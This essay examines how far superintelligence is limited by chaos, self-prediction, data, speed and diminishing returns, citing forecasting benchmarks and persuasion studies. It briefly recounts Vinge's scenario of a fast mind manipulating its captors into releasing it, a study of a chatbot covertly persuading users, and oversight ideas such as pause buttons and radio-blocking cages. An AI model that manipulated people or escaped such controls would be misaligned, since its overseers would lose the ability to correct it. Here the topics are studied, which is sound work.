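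Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, another AI model, and adjusted its starting conditions in hindsight until its forecasts matched what the atmosphere later did. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. They fitted 61 of the forecasts to 32 days of later weather, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that large weather patterns are predictable for at least that long.

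That inference is weaker than it first appears. The method used the weather of the following month to find the starting conditions, and the forecasts lost their skill at about the time those data ended. The starting conditions adjusted using GraphCast cut its error after four days by 62%, but cut Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, so part of the adjustment corrects GraphCast's own faults. The experiment does show that a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from a suitable start, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the butterfly effect. But Vonich and Hakim have no way to find that start in advance, so a forecaster still can't use it.

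### What stays predictable

Old weather records let us estimate the chance of rain in Paris on a day a year from now, even though nobody can know today whether it will rain. Heninger and Johnson point out that in simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion often remain predictable long after the details are lost. Statistics are enough for some of an agent's goals, such as selling umbrellas, which requires only the average number of wet days.

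Statistical predictions can fail too. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and others that can settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. For example, a flooded river may break through into either of two valleys, and a slight difference in the height of a bank may determine which. Ten years of records from one valley would be little help in predicting the flow in the other. Some patterns may still survive in such systems, such as the way energy is spread among large and small eddies in a fluid. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

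### Predicting oneself and one's equals

A real agent is part of the universe it predicts, unlike Laplace's intelligence, which watches from outside. The physicist David Wolpert shows in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and again in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) that being part of the universe is enough to make perfect prediction impossible.

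Wolpert starts with every complete history that a universe's laws allow. An "inference device" is anything that considers a question at some point in a history and gives a yes-or-no answer. It can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature in London, if for each possible value there is a question to which it answers yes when the quantity has that value and no otherwise, in every history where it considers the question. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, because the answer can come before or after the event.

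No device can infer its own answer. If it is asked "Will you answer no?", both yes and no are wrong. Wolpert's second theorem shows that two devices cannot both always infer each other's answers, assuming that any question to one can occur together with any question to the other. Suppose one device, Alice, is asked whether the other, Bob, will answer no, and Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes. If Alice answers yes, she is right only if Bob answers no, but then he is wrong about her. If she answers no, she is right only if Bob answers yes, and he is wrong again.

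These proofs don't assume chaos or limited computing power. Wolpert notes that they hold even for agents that can solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. The device only has to exist within the universe in question, as Scientific American explains. In *Inferring the Limits on Reality* (Ananthaswamy, 2015), Wolpert jokes that his theory limits religions by ruling out two gods who both perfectly observe everything.

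The theorems are certain but narrow. They allow a device that answers every question correctly except one contrived one. An agent can also make many predictions about itself come true by acting on them, as people do when they promise to arrive at noon and then keep the promise.

Opponents who react to each other face a more practical limit. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent wins every round. But an opponent who notices this can toss the coin instead of choosing, and then nobody wins more than half the rounds on average, however intelligent they are. A superintelligence might easily predict a human who tries to choose at random, but not one who uses a good source of random numbers.

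### Three frames of a falling apple

Even in a world with no chaos and no opponents, an agent would have to learn the laws of physics from a finite amount of data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky famously claimed that it might need very little. He imagined a superintelligence that reasons perfectly about probabilities and sees the world through a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he wrote, it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as the leading one. He supported this with a story about a civilisation of very intelligent humans who learn the physics of another universe from a few frames of data, because they have years to study each frame.

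The pseudonymous physicist titotal's 2023 rebuttal, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that far too many theories fit a few frames. Three positions of the apple give only one number about the law of its fall, the amount it speeds up between frames. Constant downward acceleration would explain this number, but so would a hidden magnet, an elastic string or the rules of a computer game.

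The frames also provide no evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Near the Earth's surface, corrections from general relativity are roughly one part in a billion, so they would change this difference by about a tenth of the width of an atom, which is too small for any webcam to detect.

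The best defence is that Yudkowsky claimed only that the agent would consider the theory. An ideal reasoner like AIXI starts with every computable theory, so its hypotheses include some version of general relativity before it sees any frame. The picture also contains much more than three positions, including the apple's shape, its shadow and perhaps some bent grass. A falling apple could also naturally lead to Einstein's theory, because a camera accelerating upwards past a floating apple would record the same motion, and Einstein built general relativity on this equivalence.

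This defence works for an agent with unlimited computation, but a finite agent has to find the theory among all the others. If it tried theories in order of length and general relativity took 1,000 bits to write down, it might have to go through about 10^301 shorter ones first. It could do much better by looking for mathematically elegant theories, as Einstein did, but he also knew that light always travels at the same speed and that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. An agent with only three frames has little reason to spend time on general relativity, and no good reason to believe it without more evidence, which it should look for by pointing the camera at the sky.

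### Steering what nobody can predict

An agent that can move its camera can usually also affect what it observes. Heninger argues that someone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently well in it. Critics in the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that this confuses prediction with control. An agent can correct errors as they appear, remove their causes, or choose a plan that works whatever happens.

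A thermostat uses only the first of these methods. It measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, without predicting the weather or when someone will open a window. This works as long as the thermostat reacts faster than the room cools and the heater is powerful enough. If the room loses 5 kilowatts through an open window and the heater supplies 2, the room will get cold even if the thermostat is intelligent and has a perfect weather forecast.

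In pinball, correcting the ball's path is much easier than predicting it. The error grows by a factor of 5 with each bounce, so predicting 12 bounces in advance requires atomic precision at the start. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce could keep it within a centimetre of the intended path for a thousand bounces by correcting its position to within 2 millimetres each time. The player needs about 2.3 new bits of information per bounce, while a forecaster needs all the bits before the first bounce.

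The rules of pinball don't allow players to touch the ball between the disks, but players do have flippers. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. One participant in the discussion quotes the writer Gwern's observation that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. Heninger's calculation is therefore a good estimate of how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path among the disks, but it doesn't give a useful upper limit on the score. Someone who ignored the rules could also block the gap between the flippers or move the ball with a magnet.

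The critics add that speed, accurate prediction and strength can partly replace one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is unstable and would escape within milliseconds without control, but the control system can be quite simple because it reacts so fast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a pendulum that stands upright when a motor shakes it very quickly, though the motor needs no information about where the pendulum is.

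Steering is harder when the agent has little power and slow feedback. In the pinball discussion, one critic argues that if a butterfly's flap can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else could stop one. This may be true, but to choose the right flap, an agent would have to forecast the weather both with and without it, and chaos prevents that. Without the forecast, the agent needs brute force, and a mature hurricane releases heat at roughly 30 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. The critic also makes a more practical suggestion: a government could change its tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build houses on the coast, which doesn't require knowing when the next hurricane will come.

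People are the hardest of these test cases. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts acknowledges that people might still be controllable if someone can feed the right signals into the system. All three methods of steering work on people to some extent. A salesperson adjusts the pitch after each reply. A locked door makes it unnecessary to predict whether anyone will try to enter. An agent that needs one helper can ask a thousand people. If each has a 1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99.99%, although the agent can't predict who.

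This works less well if the agent needs one particular person, because people, unlike a pinball, react to being steered. That person can end the conversation, ask a friend for advice or become suspicious after a few attempts. The unpredictability of the brain therefore protects a large population only weakly, and a careful individual somewhat better.

### How high the ceilings are

Lawrence made the general case for a limit on useful intelligence in a 2016 critique. Predicting the world requires simplified models, and each simplification introduces errors that accumulate as the forecast extends further ahead. Beyond some point the errors dominate, and removing them takes exponentially more computation. Since good decisions depend on prediction, he concluded that intelligence must level off, just as machine tools can be far more precise than a human hand but never infinitely precise.

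Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. Lawrence didn't claim that they are, and expected the levelling off to come well above the human level. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that any argument for a low ceiling must be consistent with what humans already do. Chaos didn't prevent people from inventing vaccines and weather satellites. The ceiling depends on how much regularity remains to be discovered, which can't be determined from chaos theory alone.

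Poor human performance isn't good evidence of a low limit on prediction either. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists perform badly. One reason is that weather forecasters repeat the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Some of the other professions may perform badly because they lack that feedback. An agent that could practise on millions of recorded cases might do much better, unless the outcomes are close to random.

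Experts have also set ceilings too low by assuming a particular method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data, but current AI models learn from about 40. The estimate is for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today. A neural network instead learns how weather patterns develop and can apply what it learns in one region to another.

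In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Results from 2026 bear on both predictions.

The prediction was roughly right about forecasting as of summer 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines. No AI had won it before, according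 to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). AI systems can win an open contest and still only tie with a team of selected professionals, because a team's combined forecast is usually better than that of most of its members.

The results on persuasion fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Trained humans were therefore well below the ceiling for those tasks. This isn't a clean test of that prediction, since giving to charity costs money but need not go against the donor's interests.

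Secret persuasion worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21. The result is reassuring about this method, but the same people could be moved much further, and a more capable system might find a better covert method.

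None of these comparisons shows where the ceiling is. Passing humans shows only that the ceiling is above human performance. A tie has at least two possible explanations: both teams may be close to the best possible forecast, in which case better bots will gain almost nothing, or the bots may have reached the human level while still improving. Chess programs were about as strong as the world champion in the mid-1990s and then kept improving. Two seasons of near-ties on Metaculus are slightly more likely if a ceiling is near, but a few months is too short to tell.

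Calculating the limit on forecasting accuracy requires knowing how much of the uncertainty is impossible to remove. Suppose that, given everything anyone could measure, an event has a 70% chance of happening. The best forecast any intelligence can make is then 70%, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. But what looks like chance to a forecaster may only be missing information. To someone watching a coin toss, the chance of heads is 50%. A robot that films the spinning coin with a high-speed camera can predict the result better, even if it is no more intelligent than the person.

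## What level of intelligence is worth reasoning about

The range between human ability and the physical maximum is probably very wide. Forethought roughly estimates that effective compute could grow by 23 orders of magnitude using only energy captured on Earth. People who argue about "superintelligence" may mean any level in this range, and a conclusion that holds at one level can fail at another.

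### The proposed levels

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He thought even this could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that five years for the prisoner is less than three minutes for them. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

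"Strong superhumanity" means intelligence that exceeds a human's in more than speed. Vinge couldn't define it precisely, but he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Most speculation assumed weak superhumanity, a human mind that only runs faster, but he thought the strong form was the better guide to a world with superhuman minds. The strong form is harder to reason about, because we can work out what a faster human could do but can't say in much detail what a strongly superhuman mind would do.

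Chalmers ranks machines by intelligence without considering speed. His top level, AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition requires a scale on which differences in intelligence can be compared. Suppose a mouse scores 0.3 and the most intelligent human 0.8 on a scale that stops at 1, as Legg and Hutter's does. AI++ would need a score of at least 1.3, which is above the scale's maximum. A machine that can't qualify as AI++ on this scale might qualify on one with no upper limit.

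Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that any of them could eventually create the others, but that each is best at different tasks. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

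Genewein and colleagues limit the tens of thousands of experts in their definition to the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise as technology improved, and the experts could match any superintelligence by first building one. Genewein and colleagues also considered a standard they call "human obsolescence", which a system meets when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. They decided against it, partly because a system would still need people to produce results that people find worthwhile.

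The differences are easiest to see with a single test case, a mind as good as a human expert's that runs 10,000 times faster.

| Level | Definition | Does the fast expert qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superhumanity (Vinge) | A human-equivalent mind, sped up | Yes |
| Strong superhumanity (Vinge) | A mind that is better in more than speed | No |
| AI (Chalmers) | At least as intelligent as an average human | Yes |
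| AI+ (Chalmers) | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | No, because speed doesn't count |
| AI++ (Chalmers) | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | No |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | Does what a human mind can do, but much faster | Yes |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields | No, because it is one mind |
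| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | At least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind | No |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | About as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years, at virtually all tasks, in about a tenth of the time or less | Not alone |

The last answer comes from counting years of work. Over ten years, 30,000 experts do 300,000 years of work. The fast mind does 10,000 years of work in one year, so it would take 30 such minds to match the experts' total in a year. But a single fast mind might beat all 30,000 experts at a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, because the experts can't divide the chain among themselves.

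### Why the maximum may not matter

Many writers accept that intelligence is finite but think its maximum has little practical importance. Their argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence has limits.
2. The limits lie far above the human level.
3. Very large consequences require only a certain threshold of intelligence, well below the limits.
4. The existence of limits therefore doesn't rule out those consequences.

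lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* gives a short version. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins had objected that there are always limits to how big and fast computers can run. lukeprog replied that the limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". A commenter asked how he knew, since some of the technology this would take might be impossible for anyone.

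The commenter had found a real gap. Let H be the human level of intelligence, L the physical limit, and T the level needed for a particular consequence. Evidence that L is far above H doesn't show that T is below L. If cold fusion is impossible, no level of intelligence is enough to build a cold fusion reactor, however far L is above H. T also depends on the task. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence can't change the result, but there is much more room for improvement in drug design or finding software flaws. Each predicted consequence therefore needs its own argument about T.

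Defining a threshold by an AI's effects avoids the need to measure its intelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop. A prepotent technology doesn't have to be better than humans at everything.

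Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the threshold argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. They think strong superiority in only one or two of these ways might give a decisive advantage, even without any improvement in the quality of thought.

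Yudkowsky and Soares get their figure for speed by comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and a fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so the transistor is ten million times faster. If it takes a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing, transistors are still 10,000 times faster. They say this is only a claim about what is physically possible, not a prediction of what a detailed simulation of a neuron would need.

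A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain appears to be physically possible. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the fast mind needs 10^19, which would take about one megawatt on the chips of 2025. A signal crosses a brain in about a millisecond, so it would have to cross the machine in about 0.1 microseconds, and light travels 30 metres in that time. Neither requirement is near a physical limit. But physics permits many machines that nobody knows how to build, and today's chips get most of their computing power from doing many operations at once, not from doing one sequence very quickly.

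The threshold itself has weaker support. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other societies without having larger or different brains. But in Mexico they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. The example shows that a small group with a few advantages can win, but not how much of its success came from better thinking.

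### Whether there is much room above humans

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that the limits of intelligence are far away. He reasons that intelligence is finite because temperature, space and speed are, and asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" But a finite limit can still be very distant. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter.

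Genewein and colleagues also list AI results that provide some direct evidence. These include a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People had searched for such proofs and flaws for years, so humans were not at the maximum in mathematics or in finding software flaws. These results don't show how much higher the maximum is.

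Kelly's better objection is that intelligence has more than one dimension. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, so animals can't be ranked by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, and that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

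This is a good reason to distrust a single number for intelligence, but the threshold argument doesn't depend on one. It requires only enough ability at the tasks that lead to a given consequence, and different machines can do different tasks. Kelly himself says that machines as a class outperform people physically, and a factory doesn't need one machine that can both lift a car and cut a watch gear. Computers are also more flexible than cranes, because the same computer can run a different program a second later.

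The AI researcher François Chollet argues for a different kind of limit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where beyond some point any improvement is marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

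As Chollet's comparison suggests, efficiency has a limit. A sphere has 19% less surface than a cube of the same volume, so rounding off a cube without changing its volume can't reduce its surface by more than that. But a ball can also get bigger, and a limit on efficiency doesn't limit what an agent can do with more speed, memory or copies. Suppose people learn half as much from each example as an ideal learner would. No machine could then learn a skill from fewer than half as many examples as people need, but it could study 10,000 times as many in the same period and pass the skill on to a million copies.

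Chollet had made a broader case in 2017, which *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarises. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He said that the environment is currently the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He also complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that "superpower" is a good description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view.

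People 20,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today but no science, so culture matters a great deal. But chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to write books, so the brain matters too. Chollet's argument is stronger against a brilliant mind that starts from nothing than against an AI system that has read much of what civilisation has written and can use the internet.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers" and that no higher kind of understanding exists. He reasons that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. If understanding is a kind of computation, and the human brain is general-purpose, then a human can understand anything that any other mind can. A machine could be faster and remember more, but people can make up for that by using computers. If Deutsch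 is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity differs from weak superhumanity only in having more memory.

The weakest step in the argument is from running a program to understanding something. A clerk could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem without understanding why the theorem is true. The clerk would also need about 30 million years, at one operation per second, to work through what a brain does in one second, if a brain does 10^15 operations in that time. So even if humans could in principle understand every idea, most ideas could take longer than a lifetime to understand.

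Deutsch also saw no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, because "we already have billions of humans". lukeprog replies that digital minds could have an enormous effect just by being fast, easy to copy and able to share goals. This reply holds even if Deutsch is right about understanding, since speed and numbers may be enough to pass many thresholds.

### How fast each step gets harder

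Intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but machines won't necessarily get there quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow by orders of magnitude in a short time.

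His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also warns against extending a curve too far. In 1960, a well-known model of population growth predicted infinitely many people by 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

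A commenter on lukeprog's page puts the problem mathematically. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, perhaps measured in time, for an agent of intelligence x to design one of intelligence y. More intelligent agents are better designers, so for any given y, f falls as x rises. But an intelligence explosion requires f(x, x + 1), the difficulty of the next step up, to fall as well. Suppose

f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²).

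More intelligent agents are then always better at designing any given machine. But f(x, x + 1) = e^(2x + 1), so each step takes over seven times as long as the one before. Good's argument that machines better than humans at design will build still better ones doesn't rule out such a slowdown.

The record for computer chips suggests a much milder slowdown. Thorstad cites an estimate that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Computing power doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more work than the last. If the researchers were programs, and each doubling let twice as many of them run, the next doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, so progress would speed up despite the diminishing returns.

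That calculation assumes that research needs only researchers, which isn't true of chips. Adding researchers may also help less than it seems. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concludes that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another commenter doubts this, because it implies that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down.

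Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis need much stronger evidence than they have given, though he doesn't claim that such an explosion is physically impossible. His argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence will rise a thousandfold within months, but a weaker reason to doubt that machines will ever pass a particular threshold, since slow growth can also get them there.

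### A human mind running 10,000 times faster

To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, a day would feel like 27 years. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, which the fast mind would get through in eight hours. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of such a mind, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. These figures are about right, since a four-hour afternoon would feel like four and a half years.

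Bostrom also imagines the fast mind watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, which is a little too long. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes to that mind. The cup would have to fall almost six metres for the drop to seem to last three hours.

| Event | Time it takes | How long it feels to the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A message from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds | 12 minutes |
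| A person pausing before answering a question | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| A fast-growing bacterium dividing | 20 minutes | 139 days |
| A typical human cell dividing | 1 day | 27 years |
| A factory making a batch of advanced chips | 3 months | 2,500 years |
| A one-year clinical trial | 1 year | 10,000 years |

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the data don't exist yet and living cells can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check them against the real system.

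A simple formula shows how much waiting matters. If a share w of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the thinking goes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/(w + (1 − w)/s).

Suppose a medical project takes four years of thinking and one year of waiting for results, so w is 0.2. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in three and a half hours but still waits a year, so the project goes only five times faster. An infinitely fast mind would save only those three and a half hours. For this project, a mind gets nearly all the benefit of speed long before it reaches any physical limit.

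The share of a project spent waiting isn't fixed, though. The fast mind could use the wait to design a better experiment, or run a hundred experiments at once. If it found a test that gave an answer in six months, the project would go ten times faster. Mathematics and much of programming involve little waiting, so the speed-up there could be close to the full 10,000. A forecast that assumes the same speed-up for every field will be wrong about most of them.

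### Designing for an all-powerful agent

Imagining an agent with no limits is still useful. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the result would be a catastrophe, he says, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the system will never have such power. He compares it to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up. The engineers would conclude that the program was badly wrong and fix it, even if the next alignment was a century away.

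Yudkowsky argues that nobody's safety should depend on guesses about what an advanced agent can't do, because those guesses may be wrong. For example, programmers might plan to watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button, but this works only if they can react in time. He would prefer a system that detects such a gain itself and pauses until someone approves it. Estimates of realistic ability are still useful as a second line of defence. For instance, designers might put the computer inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the system tries to communicate without permission.

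The test doesn't predict that any agent will be all-powerful, so the physical limits are no objection to it. But passing it isn't enough, because some failures appear only at middling levels of ability, and designers have to check those levels too. A medical system whose goal is its patients' recovery would be harmless if it knew everything, because it would always choose the right dose, but with ordinary knowledge it might confidently choose a fatal one.

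### The god scenario

Imagining extreme power can also distort people's priorities. Michael Wulfsohn, who had worked with AI Impacts, describes this in *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018). His "god scenario" is the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity. He would have put its probability well below 50%, but it still dominated his thinking. Scenarios in which progress was slower, or humans kept control of what they had built, felt much less real to him. He began to take other scenarios seriously only when he had to think about them in detail for his research.

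In the comments, Wulfsohn says he now finds it most likely that several world powers will develop advanced AI at about the same time and keep control of it. Existing institutions would then largely survive, along with their problems, such as the lack of any body that can enforce rules worldwide. Someone who thinks only about an all-powerful machine has little reason to work on international institutions, since the machine would make them irrelevant. Wulfsohn also gives more thought to the possibility that people could understand anything given enough time, which is close to Deutsch's view.

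Wulfsohn still considers the god scenario a real possibility that people should prepare for. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the same habit has led others who work on AI risk to make errors. One commenter thought that by then most of those researchers didn't believe in an extreme version, but that people hadn't done enough to describe credible alternatives.

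His warning is still good advice for anyone who has to plan. The most useful level of intelligence to assume is usually the lowest one that would produce the consequence in question, because machines are likely to reach that level first. For attacks on software, that level is far below godlike intelligence. Existing AI systems can find nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, and they don't need to become more intelligent to be a problem for the people who have to fix those flaws.

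## What the bounds allow a forecaster to conclude

In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that when superhuman intelligence arrives, people will have to throw away their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to describe specific technologies. In a 1998 discussion of the essay, he made the milder claim that progress after that point would be harder to understand than any past progress. He also ranked several possible outcomes by probability, which would make little sense if the future were completely unknowable.

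### What an insect knows about people

The programmer Hal Finney argued in 1998 that we may be able to predict a few simple things about far greater minds, at the level of detail our own models cover. He was replying to an analogy often used to support Vinge's claim, that a superhuman mind would be to us as we are to insects, which understand nothing about human society. Finney thought this proves less than it seems to, because insects probably don't understand anything. They do have a simple model of their surroundings, built into their instincts, and he thought the fair question is whether it works as well for people as for the rest of the insect's world. It often does. A butterfly flees from large animals, and some of the people who approach it do want to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive alongside humans.

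His analogy also shows how such predictions can fail. The butterfly's instinct works against nets, but not against insecticide or a farmer who ploughs up the meadow where it lays its eggs. Finney's examples are also mostly species that do well around people, while many others have died out. A forecaster may correctly predict that a superintelligence will want energy and still miss what matters most to humans.

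People have an advantage over butterflies, whose instincts reflect how large animals behaved in the past and can fail with a new kind of animal. People know about the conservation of energy, which applies to every agent, including kinds that nobody has met. A forecaster can rule out some outcomes without simulating the agent. In the 1997 argument about physical limits, Yudkowsky compared predicting a superintelligence to simulating a modern processor on an abacus, but we can know without a simulation that the processor will never find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's next move but knows that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour.

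Knowing the physical limits on an agent helps a forecaster judge what it can do, but helps much less in predicting what it will want or which of its many options it will choose.

### Ruling outcomes out and ruling them in

To rule out an outcome with an upper-bound argument, a forecaster describes the outcome exactly and shows that it would break a law of nature or mathematics, so no agent will bring it about. The argument requires no theory of the agent's mind, and it doesn't always require new physics. In 1982 physicists used rules that had been in textbooks for decades to prove that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Known physics may well imply other limits that nobody has derived yet.

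An existence argument shows that an outcome is possible by describing a design that known physical law permits. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this "exploratory engineering". LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that ordinary engineers design things to make them, while exploratory engineers design things to learn what future manufacturing could produce. Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* reproduces Drexler's three rules: explore systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer.

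Space travel is the standard example. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his point that engineers in the early 20th century couldn't build large rockets, although physicists already understood how rockets work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second. The exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen reaches about 4.4 kilometres per second, so if we ignore air resistance and other losses, the rocket has to be about 13 times as heavy full as empty. With gunpowder, whose exhaust reaches about 1 kilometre per second, it would have to be about 73,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuel could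 work and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives this example and another. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and the record might look worse if someone could count the failures. A design on paper can contain a mistake that only a prototype would reveal.

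An existence argument gives only a minimum for what future technology can do, and an upper-bound argument gives only a maximum. An outcome that no known law forbids may still be impossible for a reason nobody has found, and a more intelligent agent may find a design when nobody else can think of one.

### Possible, but at an unknown distance

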